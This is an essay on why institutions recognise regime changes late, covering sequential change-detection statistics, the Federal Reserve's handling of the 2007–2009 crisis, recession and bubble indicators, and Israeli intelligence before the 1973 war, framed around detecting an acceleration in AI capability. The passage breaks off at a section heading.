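# How institutions miss regime changes while inside them, and how an AI capability jump could be recognised in time

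## What a regime change is, and why recognising one takes time

A regime change is a lasting shift in the process that produces a series of observations, so that rules and forecasts fitted to the past stop working. The observations might be mortgage defaults, hospital admissions, troop movements or the scores of AI systems on a test. Central banks, health agencies, intelligence services and scientific monitoring programmes exist partly to notice such shifts, but all of them have at times noticed late, often while holding the data that showed the change. The same difficulty now arises with AI, where trends in progress changed in 2024 and again in 2026. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A threshold is a level that an institution writes down in advance and at which it commits itself to act or report.

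Recognition comes late in such cases partly because people did not look or did not want to know. Some delay would remain even if everyone were diligent and honest, because a real change at first looks the same as random variation. Statisticians have worked out roughly how long it takes to tell the two apart.

### Terms

When the factory across the road from a bakery closes for good, the bakery's weekday sales drop and stay down, and a baking plan fitted to last year's sales leaves unsold bread every evening. The closure is a regime change, unlike one wet Tuesday with few customers, after which sales come from the same process as before.

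The *detection delay* is the time between the start of a regime change and the moment someone recognises it. If the factory closes on 1 March and the baker rewrites the plan on 1 May, the delay is two months. A *false alarm* is a declaration that the regime has changed when it has not. For example, the baker might halve the flour order after a quiet week when customers were only away for the school holidays.

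A *leading indicator* moves before the change has its main effects, while a *lagging indicator* moves only after the change has had effects. For example, the factory canteen might cancel its standing order for rolls in January, weeks before the factory closes. The bakery's annual accounts will show the closure beyond doubt, but not until the following spring. Leading indicators tend to be more ambiguous (canteens also cancel orders when they find a cheaper baker), so an observer who wants to be early usually has to accept weaker evidence.

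All of this is easier to apply in hindsight. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) separates offline detection, where an analyst searches a complete record for the point at which it changed, from sequential detection, where the analyst must decide after each new observation whether to declare a change. Someone writing the history of the bakery can compare months of sales before and after 1 March, while the baker on 10 March has only nine days of sales since the change.

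### Three ways to be late

An institution can be late to recognise a regime change because nobody collected the signal. The baker keeps no daily record, so the drop first shows up in the bank balance. Better analysis can't recover an *uncollected* signal, so somebody has to start measuring it.

Recognition can also be late because someone collected the signal and misread it. The baker sees six weak weeks on the till roll and blames the weather. This can be a reasonable mistake, because the weather sometimes does cause six weak weeks, and a baker who rewrote the plan after every bad fortnight would do worse over the years than one who waited. The statistics below apply to misread signals.

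In other cases, someone read the signal correctly, but the reading never reached a person who could act. The Saturday assistant, whose brother worked at the factory, knew in January but isn't the one who orders the flour. Fixing a *stranded* signal requires changing who reports to whom or who has authority. More data may even make things worse by giving the people at the top more to read.

From outside, these failures look alike because the institution carries on as before in each case. Hindsight makes them even harder to tell apart, since an investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find a document that pointed to it. The useful questions are who had that document at the time and how many other documents pointed the other way. The delays also add up. A service that takes three months to collect a number, three to interpret it and three to get the interpretation to a decision-maker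 is nine months late, even if no office was slow by its own standards.

### How a test detects a change

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) quotes a popular book by Devlin and Lorden, which defines change detection as "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations." The methods grew out of factory quality control. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart introduced charts on which an inspector compares each new measurement with a fixed limit and stops the line if it falls outside. This works well for a sudden large fault but wastes evidence when the fault is small and persistent, because ten slightly high readings together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

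E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) proposed keeping a running total to detect shifts of this kind. The lecture notes *SPC slides 7* still present this method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, as the standard tool.

1. Write down two descriptions of the data: how observations scatter under the old regime, and how they would scatter under the new one.
2. For each new observation, work out how probable it is under the new description, divide by how probable it is under the old, and take the logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the observation fits the new regime better and negative when it fits the old one better.
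3. Add it to the running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a limit $h$, chosen in advance.

In symbols, with $\ell_t$ for the log-likelihood ratio of observation $t$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

Before a change the log-likelihood ratio averages less than zero, so the total keeps sinking back to the floor. After the change it averages more than zero and the total climbs. For normally distributed data whose mean moves from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_0 + d$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* gives the ratio for an observation $y$ as

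$$\ell = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\left(y - \mu_0 - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

An observation therefore counts for the new regime if it lies above the midpoint between the old and new means, and against it if it lies below. Without the floor at zero, ten quiet years would build up a large negative balance, which new evidence would have to cancel before any alarm could sound.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the test on simulated data in which the mean rises by a tenth of the standard deviation after observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With the limit at 2, the running total sets off the alarm 60 observations after the change. A limit of 1 would detect a real change sooner, but on this data it gives a false alarm at observation 112. No limit avoids this trade-off. An observer in a hurry becomes "trigger-happy", as Bartroff and Tartakovsky put it, and one who tries too hard to avoid false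 alarms detects real changes late.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, settled how good that trade can get. Fix the mean time between false alarms, counted in observations, and call it $\gamma$. Then look for the rule with the smallest average delay in the worst case, meaning the most awkward moment for the change and the most misleading run of data before it. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is roughly

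$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

where $I$ is the information each observation carries: the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once the change has happened.

The easy part of the argument, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky set it out, begins with the case where nothing has changed. If we add up log-likelihood ratios from some observation onward, the chance that the sum ever reaches $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. Page's test in effect starts such a sum at every observation and stops when any of them reaches $h$, and Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least $e^{h}$. Setting $h = \ln \gamma$ therefore keeps false alarms as rare as the institution asked. After a change, the sum rises by $I$ per observation on average, so it needs about $\ln \gamma / I$ observations to reach the limit. The hard part is proving that no other rule beats this by more than a fraction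 that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, later strengthened this approximate result by proving that Page's test is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

For the normal case $I$ follows from the formula for $\ell$. After the change the average observation is $\mu_0 + d$, the bracket averages $d/2$, and so

$$I = \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

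False alarms enter the delay only through a logarithm. Making them ten times rarer adds $2.3/I$ observations, whatever the starting point. The shift enters as a square, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. And the answer comes out in observations, not in weeks: Xie and colleagues note that 60 observations are two months of a daily series and one second of a signal sampled 60 times a second. (Their 60 was a lucky run, incidentally. A shift of a tenth of the noise carries 0.005 units of information per observation, and a climb to 2 at that rate takes about 400.)

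### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. An index of AI capability rises 15 points a year until some date and 29 points a year after it. An analyst reads the index every two months and records the change since the last reading. That change averages 2.5 points under the old regime and 4.83 under the new one, a difference of $d = 2.33$. Each change contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

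One such reading settles little. Even under the old regime about one change in eight comes out at 4.83 points or more, by chance alone. The information per reading is $2.33^2 / (2 \times 2^2) = 0.68$. Suppose the institution will put up with one false alarm in ten years, which is 60 readings. Then

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln 60}{0.68} = \frac{4.09}{0.68} \approx 6 \text{ readings}$$

or one year. During that year the index gains 29 points, almost two years of progress at the old pace, while plans that rest on the old trend allow for 15. If the analyst could halve the noise to 1 point, the information per reading would quadruple and the delay would fall to a quarter, about three months.

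Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, though, and one in 60 readings is not very rare. *XCHART Statement*, by the software company SAS Institute (1999), tabulates exact average delays for Page's test. Interpolating in those tables checks the formula for this example and three variations of it.

| Case | Lorden's formula | Exact tables, interpolated |
|---|---|---|
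| As above | 6 readings (12 months) | a little over 4 (8 to 9 months) |
| Noise of 1 point instead of 2 | 1.5 (3 months) | 1.6 to 1.7 (just over 3 months) |
| One false alarm in 100 years instead of 10 | 9.4 (19 months) | 7 to 8 (about 15 months) |
| Rise to 22 points a year instead of 29 | 24 (4 years) | about 10 (20 months) |

The formula gets the direction of every effect right but exaggerates some of them. Halving the noise actually cuts the delay to about two fifths, and when the formula predicts a year's wait, the actual wait is eight or nine months. In that time the index still gains as much as it would have in about 1.4 years at the old pace. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) includes a similar comparison of theory with simulation for a related test. When roughly one alarm in eight was false, the average delay was 10.3 observations in theory and 6.9 in simulation; when a few in a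 million were false, it was 30.2 in theory and 27.6 in simulation. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to what affects the delay than as a forecast in months. Noise matters most, followed by the size of the shift, and the tolerance for false alarms matters much less.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a simulation closer to how people measure AI. Its data are synthetic scores of many models on many benchmarks, and the analyst cannot see the underlying capability. The method identified a doubling in the pace of progress about three months after it began. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did, as one would expect if more of the data carry the signal. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered. The method caught a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. Under the formula, a bigger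 change would be detected much sooner. One possible reason for the difference is that models which leap ahead soon score near the maximum on the existing benchmarks, leaving less to measure. The difference is at least a reason to test the $d^2$ relationship before applying it to AI indices.

### What the formula leaves out

The simple form of Lorden's bound assumes that both regimes are specified in advance. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) limits its overview of the field to that case. In practice nobody knows the size of the shift beforehand, and a wrong guess can make the test miss a real change. An analyst who tunes the test above to a jump from 15 to 29 points a year has set the midpoint at 22. If the true new pace is 21, most readings count against a change, the total keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance, even though progress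 has sped up by 40%. The usual fix is to compute the running total for a range of possible shifts and use the largest. Lorden showed that, to a first approximation, this generalised test does as well as one tuned to the true shift. However, taking the largest of many totals makes false alarms more likely, so the limit has to be somewhat higher, and the computation no longer reduces to one simple update per observation.

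The old regime can be uncertain too. A few years of data on an AI index give only a rough estimate of its trend, and analysts who keep refitting the trend to the latest data will absorb an acceleration into the baseline as it happens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that company thresholds that refer to a trend need a fixed time window for it, because with a moving window progress could accelerate indefinitely without registering as a break. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, suggests fixing the delay for a change one must not miss and then finding the rule with the fewest false alarms, rather than fixing the rate of false alarms and minimising the delay. That seems the more natural approach for an institution that knows how much delay it can tolerate but has little idea how damaging a false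 alarm would be.

Real noise is rarely independent from one reading to the next. If a new benchmark suits one generation of models, it lifts several readings in a row, and a run test designed for independent noise falsely signals a shift. The review *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how the statistician T. L. Lai extended Lorden's result to dependent data by computing the log-likelihood ratio for each observation given all the earlier ones. The international standard for cumulative sum charts, part of the series *Control charts*, also covers serial dependence, as a special situation. But Lai's extension requires a model of the dependence, and estimating one takes a long, stable record, which an institution facing a novel process does not have.

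Revisions cause a separate problem, because the formula treats each observation as final. Economic statistics often change months after their first release, and a capability score inferred jointly from many benchmarks can change when new results come in. A total that was under the limit in June may turn out, on revised figures, to have passed it in April. An analyst looking back would then date the alarm to April, and might blame the institution for ignoring something that nobody could have computed at the time.

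Lorden's formula covers only the delay until the alarm, but recognition also requires someone to believe the alarm. Suppose the staff in the example see the total cross the limit, find the result implausible, and decide to wait until it reaches twice the limit. By the formula, they double the delay from one year to two. They also implicitly lower their tolerance for false alarms to one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ readings, or 600 years, a standard few committees would approve if it were stated explicitly.

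Some disbelief is still sound reasoning. Albert Shiryaev developed a Bayesian version of the problem in the 1960s, in which the analyst starts with a probability that the regime will change in any given period and raises the alarm when the probability that it has already changed gets high enough. If changes are ten times rarer, the evidence has to be ten times stronger, which adds three to four readings, or about seven months, in the worked example. An institution that has seen no regime change in thirty years is therefore right to ask for stronger evidence. It goes wrong when its starting probability is so close to zero that no evidence could overcome it in time to be useful. People's general habits in judging change, which psychologists have studied in experiments, are a further source of error.

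*A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes running Page's test at an ordinary pace until it signals, then collecting data as fast as possible until the analyst either withdraws the alarm or stops the process. Staff who doubt the first signal can then check it instead of waiting. The procedure only helps where data can be collected faster on demand, and a supervisor who depends on banks' quarterly returns may be unable to arrange that.

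## The Federal Reserve and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009

In 2007, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, had much faster data than supervisors that have to wait for quarterly returns. Its trading desk in New York talked to dealers every morning and watched short-term interest rates all day. Even so, the Fed's leaders took more than a year after the funding markets first froze to grasp how severe the crisis was. The delay is unusually easy to follow because the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's interest rate, releases verbatim transcripts of its meetings about five years later.

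### From "contained" to the August freeze, 2007

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. In the early 2000s banks bundled large numbers of them into securities, which investors around the world bought, often with money borrowed for only days or weeks. Rising defaults could therefore quickly hurt investors who had never lent to a home buyer, because their own lenders could refuse to renew their loans.

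On 28 March 2007 the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told a committee of Congress that the impact of the subprime problem on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke, 2007, *The economic outlook*). Critics have quoted "contained" ever since, usually without the rest of his testimony. Bernanke pointed out that prime borrowers were still paying on time, but he also reported a large increase in early defaults on new subprime loans. He named a worse housing slump and a spillover into jobs and spending as risks to the forecast. He put variable-rate subprime loans at a bit less than 10% of all mortgages, and mentioned the mortgage securities only to note that investors were examining them more closely. His assessment of the problem's size was weak because it left out how much short-term borrowing financed those securities.

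By 7 August the FOMC had better evidence. William Dudley, who ran the Fed's market operations, showed a chart of the share of subprime loans at least 60 days behind on payments, plotted by loan age with a separate line for each vintage (Federal Reserve, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials*). The newest loans were going bad faster than older ones had at the same age. This comparison gives earlier warning than the overall default rate, which still includes the older, sounder loans. The committee still kept its interest rate at 5¼ percent, and in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) it forecast moderate growth despite an ongoing "housing correction". According to Appelbaum (2013), in *Days Before Housing Bust, Fed Doubted Need to Act*, one of the largest subprime lenders had just filed for bankruptcy, and officials at the meeting were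 deeply sceptical that foreclosures could cause a broader crisis.

Two days later the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their subprime holdings. The European Central Bank lent banks €94.8 billion that day. The FOMC held an emergency call on 10 August, and parts of the transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, are impressive. Dudley explained that buyers of commercial paper (short-term IOUs) were now lending only overnight or for a week, so more debt came due every day. Bernanke said trading had frozen because nobody knew what the subprime assets were worth. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed joked that markets were working fine, except that the quantities in some of them "just happen to be zero".

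The Fed noticed the stress almost at once and understood much of the mechanism, but it treated the episode as a problem of market functioning, to be remedied by lending more reserves. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, had "no indication" that the large diversified banks were short of funds, but he conceded that hearing nothing from European supervisors did not prove their banks were sound. A week later, on 17 August, the committee announced in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) that the risks to growth "have increased appreciably", and in September it cut its rate by half a point. When Bernanke returned to Congress later that year for a Joint Economic Committee hearing, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess had "not been contained".

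### Relief in the spring, Lehman in the autumn

On 9 January 2008, about a month into the recession, Bernanke told colleagues that there were many signs "we may soon be in a recession". The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) quotes this and adds that he considered a "garden variety" recession an acceptable risk but worried that it might turn into something worse. The Fed's next actions show that it had noticed at least some of the danger. It more than halved its interest rate in four months, and in March it rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns.

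The trouble came after the rescue, when markets calmed down. By early April, most private economists had concluded that the economy started shrinking around the turn of the year, but Bernanke would say in public only that a recession was "possible" (The Washington Times, 2008). On 30 April he suggested to the FOMC that they might "modestly congratulate" themselves (Treasury & Risk, *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be*, 2014). The committee lowered its rate to 2 percent that day and didn't change it again until October. In June Dudley described markets as "more resilient to bad news" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of June 24-25, 2008*).

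In hindsight, the Fed's discussions in August 2008 look the worst. James Bullard, president of the St Louis Fed, said that systemic risk "has fallen dramatically" and that the committee should start to give it less weight (Calculated Risk, *Weekend Reading*, 2014). He reasoned from a definition of systemic risk as the danger that a *sudden* failure would shock firms thought to be healthy. That same month, the Fed's internal studies predicted that financial institutions would eventually record about $900 billion in losses (HuffPost, *Federal Reserve Transcripts Show Fretting About Inflation As Economy Collapsed*), but this estimate barely affected the Fed's forecast for the economy.

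Lehman Brothers, a much larger investment bank than Bear Stearns, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The FOMC met the next morning without Geithner, who was dealing with the imminent collapse of the insurer AIG. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reprints the opening pages of the meeting's transcript. Dudley reported that banks abroad were paying 6.44 percent to borrow dollars overnight, while the Fed's target for the US overnight rate was 2 percent. The US rate had hit 6 percent on Monday morning and fallen to about zero by evening. The desk had put $70 billion into the market on Monday and another $50 billion before the meeting.

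The committee left its target rate at 2 percent. It explained in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) that strains in markets had increased significantly but that earlier rate cuts should help to bring moderate growth over time, and it described inflation as high. Bernanke told the meeting that significant systemic risk remained, and also that "our policy is looking actually pretty good". As quoted by ForexLive, Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed was inclined to leave the rate alone, and Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed wanted the committee to look past the turmoil to the real economy. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, who had no vote that year, worried that the trouble in finance would spread to the rest of the economy, and BuzzFeed observed that it did in the following weeks.

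In the committee's defence, it had tools besides the interest rate. At the same meeting it approved unlimited swaps of dollars for foreign currency with other central banks, and that evening the Fed lent AIG up to $85 billion. The economic statistics also looked much better than the markets did. The most recent official estimate had the economy growing at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the spring, and consumer prices were more than 5 percent higher than a year before. An economist who trusted those figures had a respectable case for waiting. By late October Yellen was describing "a serious global meltdown", but the scale was still hard to see. In the second part of the Federal Reserve transcript for October, Geithner expected a recession at least as bad as that of 1990–91, which had been mild. In December the Fed cut its rate to nearly zero.

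### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on which change one dates it from. The FOMC's language of late October 2008 came more than 14 months after the August 2007 freeze and about ten months after the recession began. The official dating of the recession came later still. A committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions began and ended. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) confirms that the committee's latest recorded turning point was still the recovery of November 2001, although the recession was by then a few weeks old. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) placed the peak of the expansion in December 2007, twelve months earlier. The committee took longer to date the end of the recession,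 announcing on 20 September 2010 that the economy had reached its low point in mid-2009.

Part of this delay follows from the definition. The committee counts a decline as a recession only if it is significant, spread across the economy and lasts "more than a few months", so it could not have properly applied the rule in January. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* also cites the time it takes to compile statistics. The committee dates recessions for the historical record, so it can wait for a date it won't have to withdraw, but a central bank that waited for the same certainty would set interest rates a year late.

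The statistics were also wrong, mostly in ways that made the economy look healthier than it was. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after each quarter ends, then revises it for years as tax records and fuller surveys come in.

| Quarter of 2008 | GDP growth at an annual rate, first estimate | Same quarter as now estimated (approximate) |
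|---|---|---|
| January to March | +0.6% | −1.7% |
| April to June | +1.9% | +2.4% |
| July to September | −0.3% | −2.1% |
| October to December | −3.8% | −8.5% |

The estimate of GDP growth for the last quarter of 2008 went from −3.8% in January 2009 to −6.2% a month later and −8.9% in July 2011, before settling near its present value. The first negative estimate for any quarter of 2008 came out on 30 October of that year. The revisions don't fully excuse the FOMC, though, because unemployment figures change very little after publication, and the rate had risen from 5.0% in December 2007 to 6.1% in August 2008. The FOMC had the August figure eleven days before it met on 16 September.

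### Why nobody joined the pieces

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used the FOMC transcripts to ask why a committee with so much information understood so little of it. An earlier working paper version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes the method. The three sociologists ran a topic model on the transcripts of meetings from 2000 to 2008. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. The sociologists then read the transcripts closely to check the statistical results.

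Macroeconomic topics (growth, inflation, employment) dominated FOMC discussions throughout the period. Housing, subprime lending and mortgage-backed securities each came up, but nobody connected them. Fligstein and colleagues attribute this to the committee's "frame", its habitual way of deciding which facts matter and how they relate. The macroeconomics that members worked with covered housing as construction spending and household wealth, but had no obvious place for a chain running from a missed mortgage payment in Nevada, through a security, to a fund that could not renew its overnight borrowing. They also found "positive asymmetry", a tendency to read uncomfortable facts in a favourable light and treat anomalies as normal. There are many examples from the spring and summer of 2008.

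The explanation fits the record, but it proves less than it may seem to. FOMC meetings follow a fixed order of staff briefings, so a topic model might find separate topics even if the members had connected them in their heads. And some people with the same training did better. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* lists five voices that broadly understood the situation, among them Dudley, Yellen and Rosengren. Yellen is a macroeconomist by any standard. If the frame alone had blinded the committee, it should have blinded Yellen too. (Yellen still favoured holding the rate on 16 September, so understanding the situation broadly was evidently not enough.)

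The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the economies of its member countries, had a similar review. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), a report by its internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, covers 2004 to 2007. It concludes that the IMF's main message in those years was overconfident about the soundness of large financial institutions, and that the IMF played down the risks from housing booms and financial innovation. The evaluators attributed this to analytical weaknesses, organisational impediments, internal governance problems and political constraints. They put particular weight on groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a general belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely. The IMF had known of many of these problems for over a decade.

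IMF staff disputed parts of this in their reply (IMF, 2011). They pointed out that their reports on Britain and the United States had cited many of the weaknesses that later mattered, but conceded that they had misjudged how important these were to the system as a whole. The Fed, too, had collected the warning signs but misread them. The evaluators' political explanations apply less well to the Fed, because it was not assessing a government that was also its largest shareholder. However, neither investigation compares the failure with an institution that got it right, and groupthink is easy to find once a group has turned out to be wrong. The evaluation office describes its ranking of the causes as subjective.

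### The people who warned

Warnings had been public for years. A column on the economics site VoxEU lists warnings from Warren Buffett in 2003, the economists Claudio Borio and William White in 2004, and Raghuram Rajan in 2005. Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued at the Fed's own annual conference in Jackson Hole that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking risks that yield a little extra in most years and lose enormously in a rare bad one. He added that banks were keeping some of those risks themselves, and that lending between banks could freeze if they came to doubt one another's soundness. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the basic premise of Rajan's paper misguided. In the same year, Robert Shiller of Yale added housing to a new edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, with a price index going back to 1890 that showed no precedent for the boom then under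 way.

The standard reply is that somebody is always predicting a crash. Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that falls in the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Shiller himself told the Fed in December 1996 that shares were overpriced, and the main US share index then roughly doubled over the next three years or so. A central bank that acted on every respectable warning would have spent most of the 1990s trying to prevent crashes that did not happen.

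This seems right as an objection to acting in 2005, but it is a much weaker objection to remembering the warning in 2007. Rajan had described a mechanism, and on 10 August 2007 the FOMC heard an account of that mechanism as it was happening. In terms of Page's test, he had supplied the description of the new regime. Although nobody could have used his paper to predict when the crisis would start, the committee could have used it to understand what a frozen funding market was evidence of.

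### Three tools for faster recognition

Economists have since tried to replace such judgements with rules. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, proposed the best known of them in 2019, as a trigger for automatic payments to households. Let $\bar u_t$ be the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. The indicator is

$$s_t = \bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1}, \ldots, \bar u_{t-12}), \qquad \text{signal when } s_t \ge 0.5$$

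The rule is that a recession has probably begun once the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low of the past year. In current data, the rates for December 2007 to February 2008 are 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 percent. Their average of 4.97 is 0.53 points above the previous low of 4.43, which gives a signal in February. In the figures as first published, the indicator was at the threshold in April and clearly above it in May. The rule would therefore have signalled a recession to the FOMC when the May figure came out in early June, six months after the recession began, three months before Lehman failed and six months before the NBER announced the recession.

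Sahm chose the half-point threshold knowing what had happened in 2008. By her count, the rule had caught every recession since 1970 with no false alarms, but this is partly because of how she fitted it. The rule has had two real tests since publication. In 2020 it signalled a recession with the April figures, a month before the NBER's announcement, but unemployment was already 14.7% and the recession was obvious without it. It signalled again on 2 August 2024, when July's unemployment rate of 4.3% pushed the indicator to 0.53. No recession followed, and GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3% that quarter. Unemployment had risen largely because more people, many of them immigrants, were looking for work, and much less because firms were laying people off. Sahm warned at the time that the signal was probably misleading for this reason. She had fitted the rule to decades of data in which the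 two kinds of increase rarely needed to be distinguished.

The *credit-to-GDP gap* is meant to move earlier, while the danger is still building up. Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, developed it:

$$g_t = 100 \times \frac{\text{credit to households and firms}}{\text{GDP}} - \text{trend}_t$$

The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the trend in that ratio. The trend is a very smooth line, calculated with a statistical filter that uses only data available up to that date. International bank rules from 2010 use the gap as a guide for when banks should hold extra capital, starting at 2 percentage points and reaching the full amount at 10. Before the crisis, the gap was wide in the United States and far wider in Spain and Ireland. It gave no warning in Germany, where domestic credit was subdued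 and the banks lost their money on American securities. The most obvious false alarm is China, where the gap reached about 30 points in early 2016 but no general banking crisis came in the following years. Large property developers did start to default in 2021, and a defender of the indicator could count that as a correct but early warning.

In 2011, two Fed economists, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, compared the US gap as an official would have computed it at the time with the gap computed from the full record. The corrections were about as large as the gap itself. Revised data explained little of the difference; most of it arose because new observations move the end of a trend line, so nobody can be sure of the trend in the year when they need it.

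Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu designed a test for dating bubbles in real time, which they published in full in 2015. In normal times an asset price, measured against dividends or rents, wanders without any tendency to accelerate. In a bubble it grows explosively, because each rise feeds the next. The test fits the regression

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta\, y_{t-1} + \sum_i \phi_i\, \Delta y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

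where $y$ is the price ratio. If $\beta$ is zero the series wanders, and if it is above zero the series is explosive. Each month the analyst fits the regression to every stretch of data that ends in that month and exceeds a minimum length, takes the strongest evidence for a positive $\beta$, and compares it with a critical value. The first month above that value marks the start of the bubble. Trying every starting point matters because an earlier boom and bust in the record would otherwise hide a new one.

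The test detects the boom before the 1929 crash and the internet boom of the 1990s in US share prices since 1871. An earlier version by Phillips and Yu dates the start of the US housing bubble to February 2002, four years before prices peaked. The test is therefore good at detecting explosive growth but of little help in predicting when it will stop. It dates the internet bubble from November 1995, when the S&P 500 share index was at about 600. The index went above 1,500 in 2000, and its lowest close in 2009 was 676, so someone who sold on the signal never got the chance to buy back at a lower price. A more recent housing alarm also looks doubtful. In March 2022 economists using the method at the Dallas Fed reported signs of a brewing US housing bubble, but national prices dipped by a few percent and then reached new highs in 2023.

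A committee that had all three tools in 2007 would have received two early warnings that were hard to interpret and, in mid-2008, a timely warning about jobs. None of the tools would have shown the connection between the mortgages and the funding markets.

### What Congress built afterwards

In 2010 Congress tried to provide for that connection through the Dodd–Frank Act. The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the heads of the financial regulators together under the Treasury secretary. It looks for threats that cross the boundaries between regulators, and it can place a large non-bank firm such as AIG under the Fed's supervision. The Office of Financial Research, inside the Treasury, supplies the data and can demand information by subpoena. When Lehman failed, regulators could not quickly establish who was exposed to it, partly because different databases listed the same firm under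 different names. The office therefore helped to create a worldwide system of identity codes for financial firms.

The council and the office have both done less than their design allowed. The council designated four non-bank firms. One, the insurer MetLife, overturned its designation in court in 2016, and the council had released the other three by late 2018. It took the office until 2024 to set up regular data collection on a large, poorly documented part of the short-term lending market, where two parties deal directly with each other. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the main difficulty was a failure to act on known problems rather than missing data. The Fed's own review found that its supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank on file, about three times as many as for comparable banks, and had not forced it to fix them.

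## Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and 2023

The American reforms that followed 2008 lost much of their force within about ten years. Israel reformed its intelligence services after the war of October 1973, fifty years before the next major surprise attack. On Saturday 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in 19 days of fighting. On 7 October 2023, also a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. The army's Military Intelligence Directorate, whose job is to warn of war, had extensive evidence of both attacks beforehand.

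### The Concept and the alarm of May 1973

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence based its assessments on a theory that became known as the Concept. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, the theory held that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt had no such air power, so military intelligence thought war was unlikely on either front.

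The Concept came from good sources. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Stein, 2024) points out that senior Egyptian officers repeatedly said on intercepted lines that they would wait for advanced Soviet aircraft. During 1972, however, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, settled on a smaller war that did not need those aircraft. His army would cross the Suez Canal under the protection of its air defences and take a limited part of the Sinai peninsula to start negotiations over the rest. That decision was the regime change, but Israeli analysts kept watching for the aircraft, an indicator that the new strategy had made useless.

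In the spring of 1973, reports reached Israel that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and army chief of staff David Elazar began to prepare for war, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, disagreed. The Egyptian army was holding a large exercise in crossing the canal, and two exceptional sources, King Hussein of Jordan and an adviser to Sadat who spied for Israel, warned that it was a cover for a real attack. No attack came, so the costly preparations looked like a waste and Zeira looked like the better judge. According to a note in Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues.

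The absence of an attack in May was a weak reason to discount the evidence of October. In Page's test, the running total restarts from zero after a false alarm, and the limit stays the same. Israel had some reason to trust the two sources less, but no reason to ignore tanks. The absence of an attack also does not prove that the May warning was wrong. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's argument that an attacker may cancel an attack because the defender has mobilised, in which case a correct warning discredits the people who gave it.

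### "Lower than low"

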